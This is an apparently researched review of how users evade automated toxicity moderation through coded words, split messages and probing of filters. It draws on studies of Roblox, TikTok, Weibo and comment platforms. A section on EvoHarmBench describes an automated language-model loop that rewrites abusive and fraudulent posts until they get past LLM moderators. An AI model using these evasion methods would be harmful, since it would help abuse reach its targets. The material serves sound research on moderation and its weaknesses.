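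Spelling repair can even make a code harder to find. In *US AND (((THEM)))*, Tuters and Hagen trace the triple parentheses to an echo effect that an antisemitic podcast began playing over Jewish-sounding surnames in 2014. By 2016, people on Twitter were typing the parentheses around names. A filter that strips out stray punctuation before scoring deletes the code and leaves only the name.

When a code becomes too well known, its users can move to another. Several TikTok creators interviewed by Klug and colleagues preferred emojis, gestures or their own codes because they assumed that TikTok could already detect the common ones. New codes can also come from mainstream slang. The ending "-maxxing" started on misogynist forums and became general slang for self-improvement, and antisemites now attach it to words of their own.

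Benzoni concludes that blocklists can't keep up. In support of this, only 30 to 50% of the posts matched by the ISD collection's keywords were relevant. Benzoni also expects systems that compare meanings to fail, because "goyslop" appears in ordinary talk about food. The article doesn't test this, and its own method gives some reason to doubt it. After the keyword search, a language model given a written definition of antisemitism sorted the posts and reached an F1 of 0.87 against human labels. That figure covers open slurs as well as codes, so the model may have done worse on "goyslop". But it suggests that a model can often judge a coded message once a keyword search has found it.

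### Creators who expect false positives

Many people who use algospeak are not posting abuse. Klug and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators, most of them in the United States, in June and July 2022. The creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and posted about subjects including books, pole dancing, sex education and daily life.

Most of the creators had received at least one notice from TikTok saying they had broken a rule, such as those on harassment or nudity. Some had lost videos, and some had temporarily lost the ability to post. According to the researchers, all the videos behind these notices were harmless. One queer creator said TikTok always removed videos in which they reclaimed an anti-gay slur, so they replaced it with the letter "f" and a baguette emoji. Another creator, who makes educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed one for containing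 the word "harassment", while videos with a partly censored spelling stayed up.

Some creators also added the words "fake body" to videos of themselves in light clothing, hoping that TikTok would not treat the videos as nudity. This resembles adding "love" to an insult, except that the videos were harmless.

One of these creators complained of spending more time dodging the moderation bot than making useful videos. Others said their viewers found algospeak funny, but several would have preferred to use the normal words.

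The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers chose people who already used algospeak, and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part. They also had to rely on the creators' own accounts of why TikTok had acted.

Zhao measured how often creators altered words in 200,913 Chinese videos from 96 YouTube channels. In each video, a narrator retells the plot of a film. The creators often changed a word in the captions while the narrator said it normally. For example, one caption replaced the second character of 精灵 ("elf") with the letter L.

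To find these changes, Zhao had GPT-4o suggest altered terms, then checked them by hand to build a dictionary of 2,067 terms. The study counts only Chinese characters replaced by Latin letters, the form of algospeak closest to misspelling. It does not count emojis, omitted words or codes such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so its totals for algospeak are too low.

About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Even the words in the dictionary usually appeared in their normal form. Zhao's counts for all topics add up to about 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. The rate was highest for words about killing, at 5.5%, followed by poison and drugs at 4.3% and weapons at 3.5%.

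A plot summary that mentions a murder doesn't threaten anyone, so altering "kill" in one doesn't hide anything harmful. Some altered words have no connection to abuse. Creators altered terms such as "first" and "most" more than 10,000 times, probably because Chinese law bans absolute claims in advertising. Zhao chose film retellings because they contain a lot of text about violence and sex, and videos about pets or comedy would probably have fewer alterations.

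### Hiding harmful messages

The same methods work for people who do have something to hide. In 2012 Instagram started blocking searches for some hashtags that promote eating disorders, and users responded by respelling them. For example, "#thighgap" became "#thyghgapp". *Thyghgapp* by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) covers 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Posts with the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

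The university's headline also claims that bans make things worse, which is harder to establish because the most committed users may also be the most willing to learn new tags, and their posts may have been darker from the start. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) offers contrary evidence. It compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed echo chambers that amplified support for anorexia. Chancellor suggested a compromise in which the tags stay searchable but the results page links to organisations that offer help.

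Platforms can still search for and block a respelled hashtag, but users can avoid this by leaving hashtags out. For *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) searched Instagram usernames and profile descriptions and followed related topics on Tumblr to find accounts that promoted eating disorders. Only 561 of the 1,612 Instagram posts and 218 of the 1,000 Tumblr posts in the study had hashtags.

Gerrard had no comparison group, so some of these people may have disliked hashtags. But their profiles showed what the accounts were about, and a message-level score doesn't include profiles. The platforms also helped people find the content. When Gerrard followed the topic "bulimia", Tumblr promised to deliver "all the best things" about it.

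It is often hard to tell whether these communities are hiding harm. Gerrard points out that posts promoting eating disorders appear alongside posts about recovery, and that some people go there for support they can't find elsewhere. Toxicity scores also measure this kind of harm poorly, because a post can encourage someone to starve in polite language and so may score low even without coded words.

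Abuse with a clear target is a simpler case. In 2016, 4chan users reacted to Google's work on software to detect harassment by starting a campaign to use company names as slurs. They wrote "Google" for Black people, "Skype" for Jews and "Yahoo" for Mexicans. Blocking these words would have blocked many ordinary conversations about computers. The rest of the sentence could still give the code away, for example in a complaint about "Googles" moving in next door.

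Zhang and colleagues collected 620,045 posts about games from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, then used language models to identify the toxic posts and the words that made them toxic. On Weibo, 39.9% of the distinct toxic terms were indirect, using slang, abbreviations, substituted characters or emojis, compared with 22.8% on Reddit.

These percentages count each term once, however often people used it. They also include slang that may not be a disguise. Slang and memes account for 26.5 of the 39.9 percentage points on Weibo, and the researchers could not establish why people used them. Players, for example, may use an insulting nickname for a rival group mainly to show which side they are on. But the count also leaves out every toxic post that the language model missed, which may include the best disguises.

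Toxic Weibo posts with at least one of these features received an average of 26.8 comments, compared with 8.4 for other toxic posts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that indirect wording helps posts avoid Weibo's visibility limits. The difference may also arise because insider slang is common in fights between fan groups, which would attract comments anyway. The study did not compare two versions of the same post.

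Perspective performed poorly on posts from these communities. Even at the threshold with the best F1 score, it caught only 58% of the toxic posts in a hand-labelled Weibo sample, and only 37% of the posts it flagged were toxic. Coded language can't be the whole explanation, because Perspective caught even fewer toxic posts on Reddit (39%), where people used less indirect language. DeepSeek-V3, a language model given instructions and five examples, caught 80% of the toxic Weibo posts, and 84% of the posts it flagged were toxic.

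### Real and imagined penalties

Some of the penalties people try to avoid are real. Anyone could check Instagram's hashtag bans by searching for the tags, and TikTok notified creators when it removed their videos. Shadowbanning, in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them, is much harder to check. Five of the 19 creators thought TikTok had shadowbanned them. Three others suspected that people sometimes blame shadowbanning when a video is just unpopular, and one of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

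TikTok says it notifies users when their content breaks its rules, but Klug and colleagues cite earlier research which found that it had limited the reach of disabled and obese creators who had broken no rules. Creators therefore have some reason to doubt what TikTok says about its moderation, even if they are wrong about a particular video.

Many Chinese creators write 米 ("rice", pronounced *mi*) when they mean money. Liang Li, vice president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, said that the supposed ban behind such terms was a rumour and that the platform's wording restrictions apply to online sales, not to ordinary users. Douyin also claims that it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. If both statements are true, creators gain nothing from changing these words, because the normal spelling is allowed and the altered one wouldn't hide anything.

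Of the 96 YouTube channels in Zhao's study, 73 also had accounts on Douyin, usually with a much larger audience. Zhao suspects that the creators write captions to suit what they believe about Douyin's rules, then upload the same video to YouTube to save work. Fear of a rule on one platform can therefore lower toxicity scores on another that has no such rule.

Creators seem to respond to explicit warnings. Douyin tells sellers to avoid absolute claims, and creators altered words such as "first" and "most" 3.0% of the time in videos that contained an advertisement, compared with 2.2% in other videos from the same channels on the same days. But they altered words about the police less often in the videos with advertisements (1.3% against 3.3%), and altered fewer words overall. Zhao had expected creators with money at stake to be more careful about everything. Only 498 videos contained such advertisements,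 so these differences may not be typical.

Creators can also consult commercial tools that warn them about risky words. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of the captions, then ran two of these tools on it. The tools flagged thousands of terms that the creators had not altered and missed 110 of the 171 that they had. Evidently, not everyone follows the same list of forbidden words.

Zhao argues that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms do. The study supports the claim that beliefs matter, but it has no data on which captions platforms restricted, so it can't show how many of those beliefs are false. A better test would post similar videos with normal and altered captions and compare how many people see them. The evidence so far suggests that people learn from real penalties and then avoid many words that would not have been penalized.

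### The effect on the average score

The average toxicity score doesn't depend on whether the threat of a penalty was real. Suppose a page has three comments: a woman's account of her own sexual assault, an insult and a thank-you note. Only the insult is harmful, and the scores below are invented.

| Who uses a code | Assault account | Insult | Thank-you note | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
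| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| The woman | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| The person insulting someone | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The average toxicity score falls when the woman writes "SA", although her comment was never harmful. It also falls when the other writer replaces the insult with a code, even though the target still gets the insult. If both use codes, the average falls by almost 90% while the amount of harm stays the same.

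The woman's coded wording makes her comment's score more accurate, because the comment is harmless and now scores low. Coding the insult makes its score less accurate and reverses the order of the two comments. In the last two rows, the woman's comment about the assault scores higher than the insult, so a moderator that removes the highest-scoring comment would delete hers and leave the insult up.

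The real changes could be smaller than in this example. None of these studies scored the same messages before and after people coded them, and a newer classifier may already treat "SA" or "unalive" like the words they replace. Even so, we can't tell from the average alone whether people have become kinder, more cautious about harmless subjects or better at disguising insults.

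## Meaning split across several messages

Suppose a player in an online game types "Your face", "looks like", "my dog's" and "dinner" as four separate messages. A classifier might score each one 0.1, but score the same words 0.9 in a single message (these scores are invented). Nothing is misspelled or in code, and the other players can read the insult because the four messages appear one below the other.

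A better classifier would not help if it still scored one message at a time. If the first message is "Your parcel" instead, the four messages still score 0.1 each, but the whole sentence is harmless. Any calculation that uses only these scores, such as their average, sum or maximum, therefore gives the same result for the insult and the remark about dog food.

Even a perfect classifier would have to give "dinner" a low score if it saw only one message at a time. Suppose players send the word 1,000 times a day, and ten of those messages complete an insult. The most accurate score for the word alone is 0.01. A platform with a threshold below 0.01 would catch the ten insults, but it would also act on 990 harmless messages. More training can teach a classifier to recognize a misspelling or a code, but it can't teach it the content of messages it never receives.

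### What the average makes of four fragments

Splitting a message also changes the reward R, which is the negative of the average score of the visible messages. The table starts with six harmless messages that score 0.15 each.

| Visible messages | Number | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six harmless messages | 6 | −0.150 |
| The same six and the insult in one message | 7 | −0.257 |
| The same six and the insult in four fragments | 10 | −0.130 |
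| The same, after the moderator deletes one fragment | 9 | −0.133 |

A moderator trained on R would delete the insult if it came in one message. When the insult comes in four fragments, R is higher than for the harmless chat alone, because each fragment scores below the average. The moderator would then lose reward by deleting any of them. A reward based on the sum of the scores would penalize the moderator for the fragments, but only by 0.4 instead of 0.9.

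### Two million messages from Roblox

Roblox, a games platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children, filters its chat before other players see it, replacing blocked text with hash marks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) studied what gets past this filter and how users respond to it.

Roblox has no tool for collecting chat, so the researchers joined public servers of four popular games and recorded the screen. They covered the versions for ages 9 and up and for ages 13 and up, then used software to read the text from the images. The software recovered 92% of the messages in two hours of chat that the researchers had also typed out by hand. In total, they collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, about 4%.

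The researchers grouped the messages into blocks of 50, and two annotators labelled 2,000 blocks by hand. The annotators judged 287 of the 1,967 English blocks unsafe for minors. The researchers used these labels to compare four language models on their own computers. They had the best one, gpt-oss-120b, sort the whole collection, then read samples of the blocks it had called clearly unsafe and agreed with it on 322 of 440. The harms that had passed the filter included sexual approaches to minors, bullying, threats and requests for personal information. Some became visible only over the course of a conversation.

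To study evasion, the researchers picked users with at least seven masked messages and read what those users wrote around the masked text. They stopped when further users showed no new methods. By then they had read 12,612 messages from 94 users and found six kinds of evasion.

| Kind | What the user does |
| --- | --- |
| Multi-line fragmentation | Spreads the message over several lines |
| Lexical retry | Rephrases the message or writes numbers as words |
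| Altered spelling | Adds, drops or changes letters |
| Code word | Uses an abbreviation or a substitute |
| Leet speak | Replaces letters with similar symbols or digits, as in "h4cker" |
| Probing | Tries several versions to learn what the filter allows |

Fragmentation was the most common method in the messages the researchers reviewed, though they give no counts. After the filter masked a whole sentence, some users sent it again a few words at a time. Others broke a single masked word in two. Users also combined methods, for example by splitting a sentence and abbreviating its last word.

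The study is qualitative and can't show how common evasion is. It covers users whom the filter had caught repeatedly, who wrote an average of 134 messages each, compared with 19 for all users. Some of the apparent evasion may also come from transcription errors. The software often misread hash marks as the letter H or the digit 4, so one of the code words in the study, "f4" for a swear word, could in some cases be a word that Roblox had partly masked.

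The sorting by gpt-oss-120b was also unreliable. It found 71.4% of the unsafe hand-labelled blocks (the paper's discussion says 72.4%), and only about 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. These figures imply it flagged about a quarter of the safe blocks. The test counted a block as flagged unless the model called it clearly safe. The researchers read only blocks that the model called clearly unsafe, so they may have missed a larger share of the unsafe blocks than the test suggests. The model's instructions also listed any talk about being gay or lesbian as clearly unsafe, so the number of flagged blocks is a poor measure of danger.

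Kaushik and Hasan conclude that Roblox largely judges messages one at a time. They could not inspect the filter or learn whether it uses a score, but the fragments that got through fit this explanation.

Many people split messages without trying to evade anything. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023) uses chat collected from two Ubisoft games, where the average line had three to four words. A platform therefore can't treat a run of short messages as a sign of evasion. Short lines can also go without a score. When the researchers tested Perspective on game chat and news comments, it returned an unsupported-language error for roughly 13% of the lines.

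### How often context changes a rating

Most research on context is about ordinary replies, not split messages. It compares ratings from people who see only a comment with ratings from people who also see the one before it. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) did this with 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The label changed for 13 of them (5.2%) when raters saw the previous comment. Nine became toxic and four became harmless.

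A larger study by Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, found a similar share of changes but in the opposite direction. It used 10,000 comments from news sites. One example is "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile unless the previous comment asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in its name. With context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. Many of these changes were small, and only about 5% of the comments changed from toxic to harmless or the reverse. Some changes may reflect different raters, since ten people rated each comment without context and five others rated it with context.

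The share is much higher in conversations chosen because they contain hateful words. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had people label 6,846 Reddit replies as hateful, neutral or opposed to hate. Seeing the previous comment changed the label for about 38% of the replies. For example, "Found the short guy!" looks neutral until one sees that it answers a complaint about tall people and airline seats. Of the replies labeled hateful with context, 34% had looked neutral without it, and of those labeled as opposed to hate with context, 19% had looked hateful without it.

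In other studies, context mostly made comments look less toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that most changes in judgment were from toxic to harmless. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which context cut the share of tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. Reading the conversation may therefore help people whose harmless comments sound rude at least as much as it helps catch abuse.

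None of these figures is an upper limit on how much abuse people could hide by splitting it across messages. The writers were mostly replying to someone, so few of their comments needed context. If users learned that fragments pass a filter, the share of comments that need context would grow.

Studying longer conversations is difficult because raters have to read them. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters more than the previous comment, the raters tended to ignore the context completely. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) cut Reddit threads into pieces of about five comments because they considered it impractical to have raters read dozens. Abuse that develops over 50 lines, as in some of the Roblox chats, would not fit in such a piece.

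### Whether classifiers use the context

A classifier does not necessarily use the earlier messages it is given. Perspective had a context field but did not use it, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues pasted the previous comment in front of the one they wanted to score. The AUC rose from 79.3 to 81.9, but the difference could have been due to chance. None of the other classifiers they tried improved consistently with context.

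Xenos and colleagues found that pasting in the previous comment reduced Perspective's error on comments for which context had moved the human rating by at least 0.2. The error on these comments remained high, however, and they were so rare that the improvement disappeared in the average over all comments. Too much context can also make a classifier worse, as it did when Menini and colleagues added all the relevant tweets.

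Context helped more in game chat, where a single line contains little information. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier, ToxBuster, to sort lines from the shooter Rainbow Six Siege into harmless chat and several kinds of toxicity, and varied how much earlier chat it received.

| Earlier chat that ToxBuster receives | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 77.4 |
| The player's own lines | 78.9 |
| All lines that the player could see | 81.7 |
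| All lines, including the other team's private chat | 81.7 |

A player's own lines are enough to reassemble a split insult, but the study does not report how much of the gain came from split insults. Telling the model who wrote each line raised the F1 further, to 83.3%. Older tricks such as misspelling still worked, though. In a sample of 100 toxic lines that ToxBuster missed, 65 got through because of misspellings and only 5 because their toxicity depended on context.

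Language models can use other kinds of context too. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gave four models a short description of the video or post that people were commenting on, which raised the share of toxic comments they caught by 12 percentage points on average. The models flagged one comment, which asked why people had elected "a sick person", only when given the context that it was about a politician who had struggled in an interview. A description of the video would not help detect an insult split across four messages, however, because the information missing from each message is in the other three.

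A detector's high score on a set of conversations can also be misleading. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads whole dialogues and sorts them into five categories, such as violence and gambling, with an F1 of 0.93 to 0.95. They also tested it on pairs of dialogues with the same last message but different earlier ones. The detector got both dialogues right in almost no pairs, and it often flagged the harmless ones. It may have learned to recognise topics and typical words without learning how earlier messages change the meaning of the last one.

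Their training data also had a gap. They kept a Reddit dialogue only if its average Perspective score was at least 0.6, then had reviewers check it. A dialogue of four fragments scoring 0.1 each would never have reached those reviewers. A detector trained on data selected this way has few examples of the conversations that message-level scores miss.

### The cost of reading everything

Scoring messages in the context of the whole conversation takes much more computing than scoring each one alone. The average Rainbow Six Siege match in the ToxBuster data had 69 lines of chat. If a classifier scores each line together with all the lines before it, it has to process 2,415 lines, or 35 times as many. A platform could instead score each block of 50 lines once, but then the first line in each block wouldn't be scored until 49 more had been posted.

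Processing time also depends on the type of model. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) reports that small classifiers need less than 10 milliseconds per message on an ordinary processor, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached over the internet, take 700 to 1,100. Both GPT models are now old, and the times are for single messages. At 10 milliseconds each, a billion messages a day would keep about 116 processors busy around the clock. At one second each, about 11,600 requests would be running at any moment.

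Kaushik and Hasan suggest saving the slower models with longer context for users whose messages the filter often masks. They also want Roblox to share information about these users between games. This would need far less computing, but it would miss people who split their messages from the start and so never trigger the filter. It would also put users whose messages are often masked by mistake under closer surveillance.

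The loss of privacy is harder to measure. To score one person's message in context, a platform has to keep and process what other people wrote, including people who have broken no rules. The ToxBuster results suggest that a platform could leave out the other team's private chat, which added nothing. But if it used only the player's own lines, it would get about a third of the improvement.

Privacy also makes this research hard to check. Ubisoft can't publish its game chats for legal and privacy reasons, and Kaushik and Hasan keep their recordings on an offline drive. They did not ask the players for consent, partly because they expected people to behave differently if they knew about the study. Their university's ethics board approved this, and they replaced usernames and removed personal details before analysing the messages.

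## How users find wording that passes, and what limits them

When a platform blocks a message, the writer can reword it and try again, learning something each time about what the classifier flags. Some of the Roblox players did this deliberately. How quickly a writer finds wording that passes depends on what they see after each attempt and what they lose when an attempt fails.

### What each signal reveals

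The table lists the signals roughly in order, starting with the one that gives the writer least to work with.

| Signal | What the writer learns |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer views or replies | Very little, since the post may just be dull |
| Removal with a notice | The message broke a rule, and sometimes which one |
| Warning before posting | The draft is over the threshold, and nobody else has seen it yet |
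| Masked words | Roughly which words the filter reacted to |
| Public scoring tool | The score of any text, without posting it |
| Score with highlighted words | The score and the words that raise it |

A score helps users find wording that passes more than a warning does, because it shows partial progress. Suppose a site warns writers when a draft scores above 0.8, and a writer lowers a draft's score from 0.95 to 0.88 by respelling one word. A writer who can see the score knows that the change helped, but one who sees only warnings can't tell, because both versions trigger the same warning.

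Hiding the score slows the search for wording that passes but doesn't stop it. A writer can disguise every suspicious word at once and, if that version passes, restore the words one at a time until the site rejects the message. On a live site, this is awkward because every version that passes is published. A separate scoring tool lets the writer test versions without publishing them. Even after Perspective closes, anyone can run an open classifier such as Detoxify on their own computer without exposing the attempts to any platform.

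### Hiding posts without telling the writer

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, tested a filter that gives writers almost no feedback. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two trials there with 100,000 users each. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored new posts and comments with Perspective and hid those scoring 0.70 or more from the feeds of half the users. Those users viewed offensive posts 95% less often, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on how many offensive posts and comments people wrote.

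Nextdoor's trial showed that seeing fewer offensive posts didn't change what people wrote. This is limited evidence about evasion, because Nextdoor chose at random whose feeds to filter, not whose posts to hide. Writers in both groups could lose readers in the same way, so the trial can't show how writers respond when that happens.

A Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, cited by Grüning and Katsaros, found that people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed a comment and told them. When Facebook only hid the comment, the study found no significant change. People who don't know that a platform has hidden their comment have little reason to try another wording, but they also can't correct the mistake if a harmless comment scored too high.

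### Warnings before posting

A warning can reach angry people before they send something they might regret. They also learn from it that their current wording won't or might not pass.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on Twitter with 219,052 users. Half of them got a warning when they were about to send a reply that Twitter's software classified as offensive. They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Users in the warning group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by users who got no warnings.

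The same classifier triggered the warnings and counted the offensive replies, so a user who responded to a warning by disguising an insult would have lowered the count as much as one who deleted it. Before the experiment, annotators agreed that 95% of a sample of flagged replies were toxic. But that check didn't cover unflagged replies, which would include any successfully disguised insults.

Users were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw a warning, and increasingly sent their replies unchanged as the warnings were repeated. Most of them may have got used to the warning, but anyone who had learned to avoid it would no longer trigger it, and so would be missing from the later figures.

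OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, ran a trial with Jigsaw that looked at the edits users made after a warning. The trial began in May 2020 and covered about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* is the company's own account. OpenWeb later extended the warnings to 41 publishers, and Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* reports what happened to 1.9 million comments that triggered one in January 2021.

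| Response to the warning | 2020 trial | January 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited the comment | 34% | 33% |
| Posted it anyway | 36% | 30% |
| Left | 12% | 21% |
| Reposted it to test the feature | 18% | 16% |
| Share of edits that avoided automatic rejection | 54% | 58% |

The people who reposted their comments probed the system without changing their wording, either by refreshing the page or by trying again as a reply to someone else.

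Simon's account lists "tricked the automated system" as one type of edit but gives no figure for it in the text. Inquirer Technology's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* (2020) gives a figure of 25.8% for such edits, which included deliberate spelling errors and spaces between letters. The article describes this as a share of users and says nearly another 30% removed the offensive text. Together, the two groups exceed the 34% who edited anything, so the figures are probably shares of the edited comments. In that case, about 9% of the users who got a warning tried to trick the classifier by editing.

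Other edits could pass without being much kinder. OpenWeb sorted edits by what the writer had done. In one example of a completely rewritten comment, a string of sexual insults became "Waters you’re headed to hell!!"

OpenWeb counted the trial as a success partly because the approval rate was 2–4% higher for users who got warnings. But approval depends on OpenWeb's moderation system, so disguised wording that got past it would also raise the rate. Lang reports that users at the original sites edited more over time and got more comments published, and takes this as evidence that they were learning. The figures would look the same whether they were learning to be civil or learning what passes. Lang does say OpenWeb needs to study users' intentions to interpret the results better.

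OpenWeb tried to limit users' search for wording that passes by giving them only one chance to rethink each comment. *Posting Content and Comments*, a design guide from the Anti-Defamation League, recommends a similar limit, plus a delay before the next attempt. It also quotes a remark that some users tried to trick the system, "but not as much as we thought".

### When writers can see the score

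In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people get much more detailed feedback. Their tool shows a toxicity score that changes as the user types, highlights words that raise the score, and suggests replacements that would lower it. The score comes from a version of BERT trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

Fifty people each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor, then four more with RECAST. The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments edited without the tool, but only 2.4% of those edited with it. Wright and colleagues then had 1,458 other people compare the edited comments. These raters found the ones edited with RECAST more toxic on average, though both sets kept the original meaning equally often.

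The tool was most misleading for the worst comments. People often made a very toxic comment much milder when they edited without the tool, but tended to stay close to the original when they used it, perhaps because replacing one highlighted word was enough to lower the score. The tool's one benefit was that edits made comments worse less often. One participant found that an affectionate sentence containing a swear word scored 100%, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%.

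These participants were paid to make other people's comments less toxic and were not trying to evade anything. Everyone used the plain editor first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. Still, the experiment shows that giving writers a detailed score can make the classifier's ratings diverge from people's, even when the writers mean well.

People who want to cause harm might use a visible score differently. For *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues held workshops with 18 people, including online moderators, experts on cyberbullying and people who had sent abusive messages they later regretted. Participants imagined a phone keyboard that detects toxic messages as the user types.

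All the groups expected determined users to get around the tool. One expert thought users who grew tired of the warnings might send a voice note instead. All the groups also worried that people would treat the score as a game. One moderator imagined a contest over "who can be the most hateful with a percentage score", and another expected people to share screenshots of their results. These users would be trying to raise their scores, so their messages would be easy for a classifier to detect.

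The workshops collected predictions, so they can't show how often any of this happens. Warner and colleagues suggest showing only whether a message is toxic, without a percentage, and perhaps using a vaguer word such as "inappropriate". They admit that this makes the system less transparent, which is a drawback for someone whose dialect the classifier misclassifies. They also point out that if the keyboard uses the same classifier as the platform, writers can use it to test their wording before they post.

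### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (2026) automated the whole search. Jian, Cui and colleagues started with 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Users had disguised these posts well enough to get past moderation, and other users later reported them. About a fifth are abusive, and the rest are pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, or advertising that directs people elsewhere. The researchers sorted them into 229 clusters of posts with similar meanings and disguises.

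For each cluster, a language model rewrites all the posts using one strategy. The moderator under test, also a language model, decides whether to block each rewritten post and gives a reason. A third step compares the rewritten post with the original and rates from 0 to 1 how recognisable the harm still is. Another step uses all this feedback to propose a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it gets a higher score. The loop runs for up to 12 rounds.

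The score of a strategy on a cluster of n posts is

score = (1/n) × (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ)

where b is 1 if the post passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and c is the rating for recognisable harm. Suppose that one post passes with a rating of 0.9, another passes with 0.2 and the moderator blocks a third. The score is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. For the final results, a post counts as a success only if it passes with a rating of at least 0.5, so here the success rate would be one in three. Without this condition, the program could succeed by turning every threat into a remark about the weather.

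Jian and colleagues tested seven leading language models of the time. The first column below shows how often each model missed the original posts, and the other columns show the success rate after rewriting.

| Moderator | Original posts | After rewriting | Abuse only, after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
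| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

A single test of the original posts would therefore have found less than half of the weakness. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. The figure for abuse, which is the most relevant to toxicity scores, was the lowest of the five categories. There may be fewer ways to disguise an insult because it still has to sound insulting, whereas an advertiser only has to get a contact address to the reader.

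The increase depends on the rewriting model as well as on repetition. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, partly because it refused fewer requests. When Jian and colleagues replaced it with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the success rate against Gemini fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, only slightly above the 37.1% that users had achieved with their own disguises. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the rate was only 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or made the posts comply with the rules.

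An ordinary user has a harder task than this program. The program got a reason for every decision and could try a strategy on up to 25 posts at once, with no risk of losing its account. OpenWeb's users got one chance per comment. But users can share what they find. When Jian and colleagues tried posts rewritten to pass GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini unchanged on the other two, about half still succeeded (48.7% to 55.4%).

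The program that checked whether the harm was still recognisable made mistakes. Human annotators looked at 438 rewritten posts that had passed a moderator, and saw the harm in 84% of those the program had rated recognisable and 77% of those it had not. Because the program also wrongly counted some posts as successes, the reported success rate isn't quite the conservative lower bound that Jian and colleagues infer from this result. If these percentages hold for the seven leading models, the true average success rate is between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the failures the moderator had blocked. The program also compared each rewritten post with the original, which a reader on a platform can't do.

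Training on more examples did not help much against this kind of search. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. The search's success rate fell by 3 percentage points for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

The results may differ in other languages, since Chinese has many characters that sound alike or can be split into parts. The test also included no harmless messages, so the table can't show which of these models would do best on a real platform. The instructions for advertising posts told the moderators to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient, to avoid annoying ordinary users.

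### How much disguise readers can follow

A writer who keeps altering a message will eventually get it past almost any classifier, but by then nobody may understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this limit with a logistic curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

The variable d is the amount of alteration, such as the number of replaced words, and U(d) is the share of readers who still understand the message. Half of readers understand it at d = β, and α sets how steeply that share falls around this point. With α = 2 and β = 3, for example, 98% of readers understand a message with one altered word, 88% with two, 50% with three and 12% with four.

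Fillies and colleagues call the point where most readers no longer understand the message the Majority Understandable Modulation, or MUM. The chance that a classifier detects the message falls along a similar curve, and disguise works best when that chance drops before readers' understanding does.

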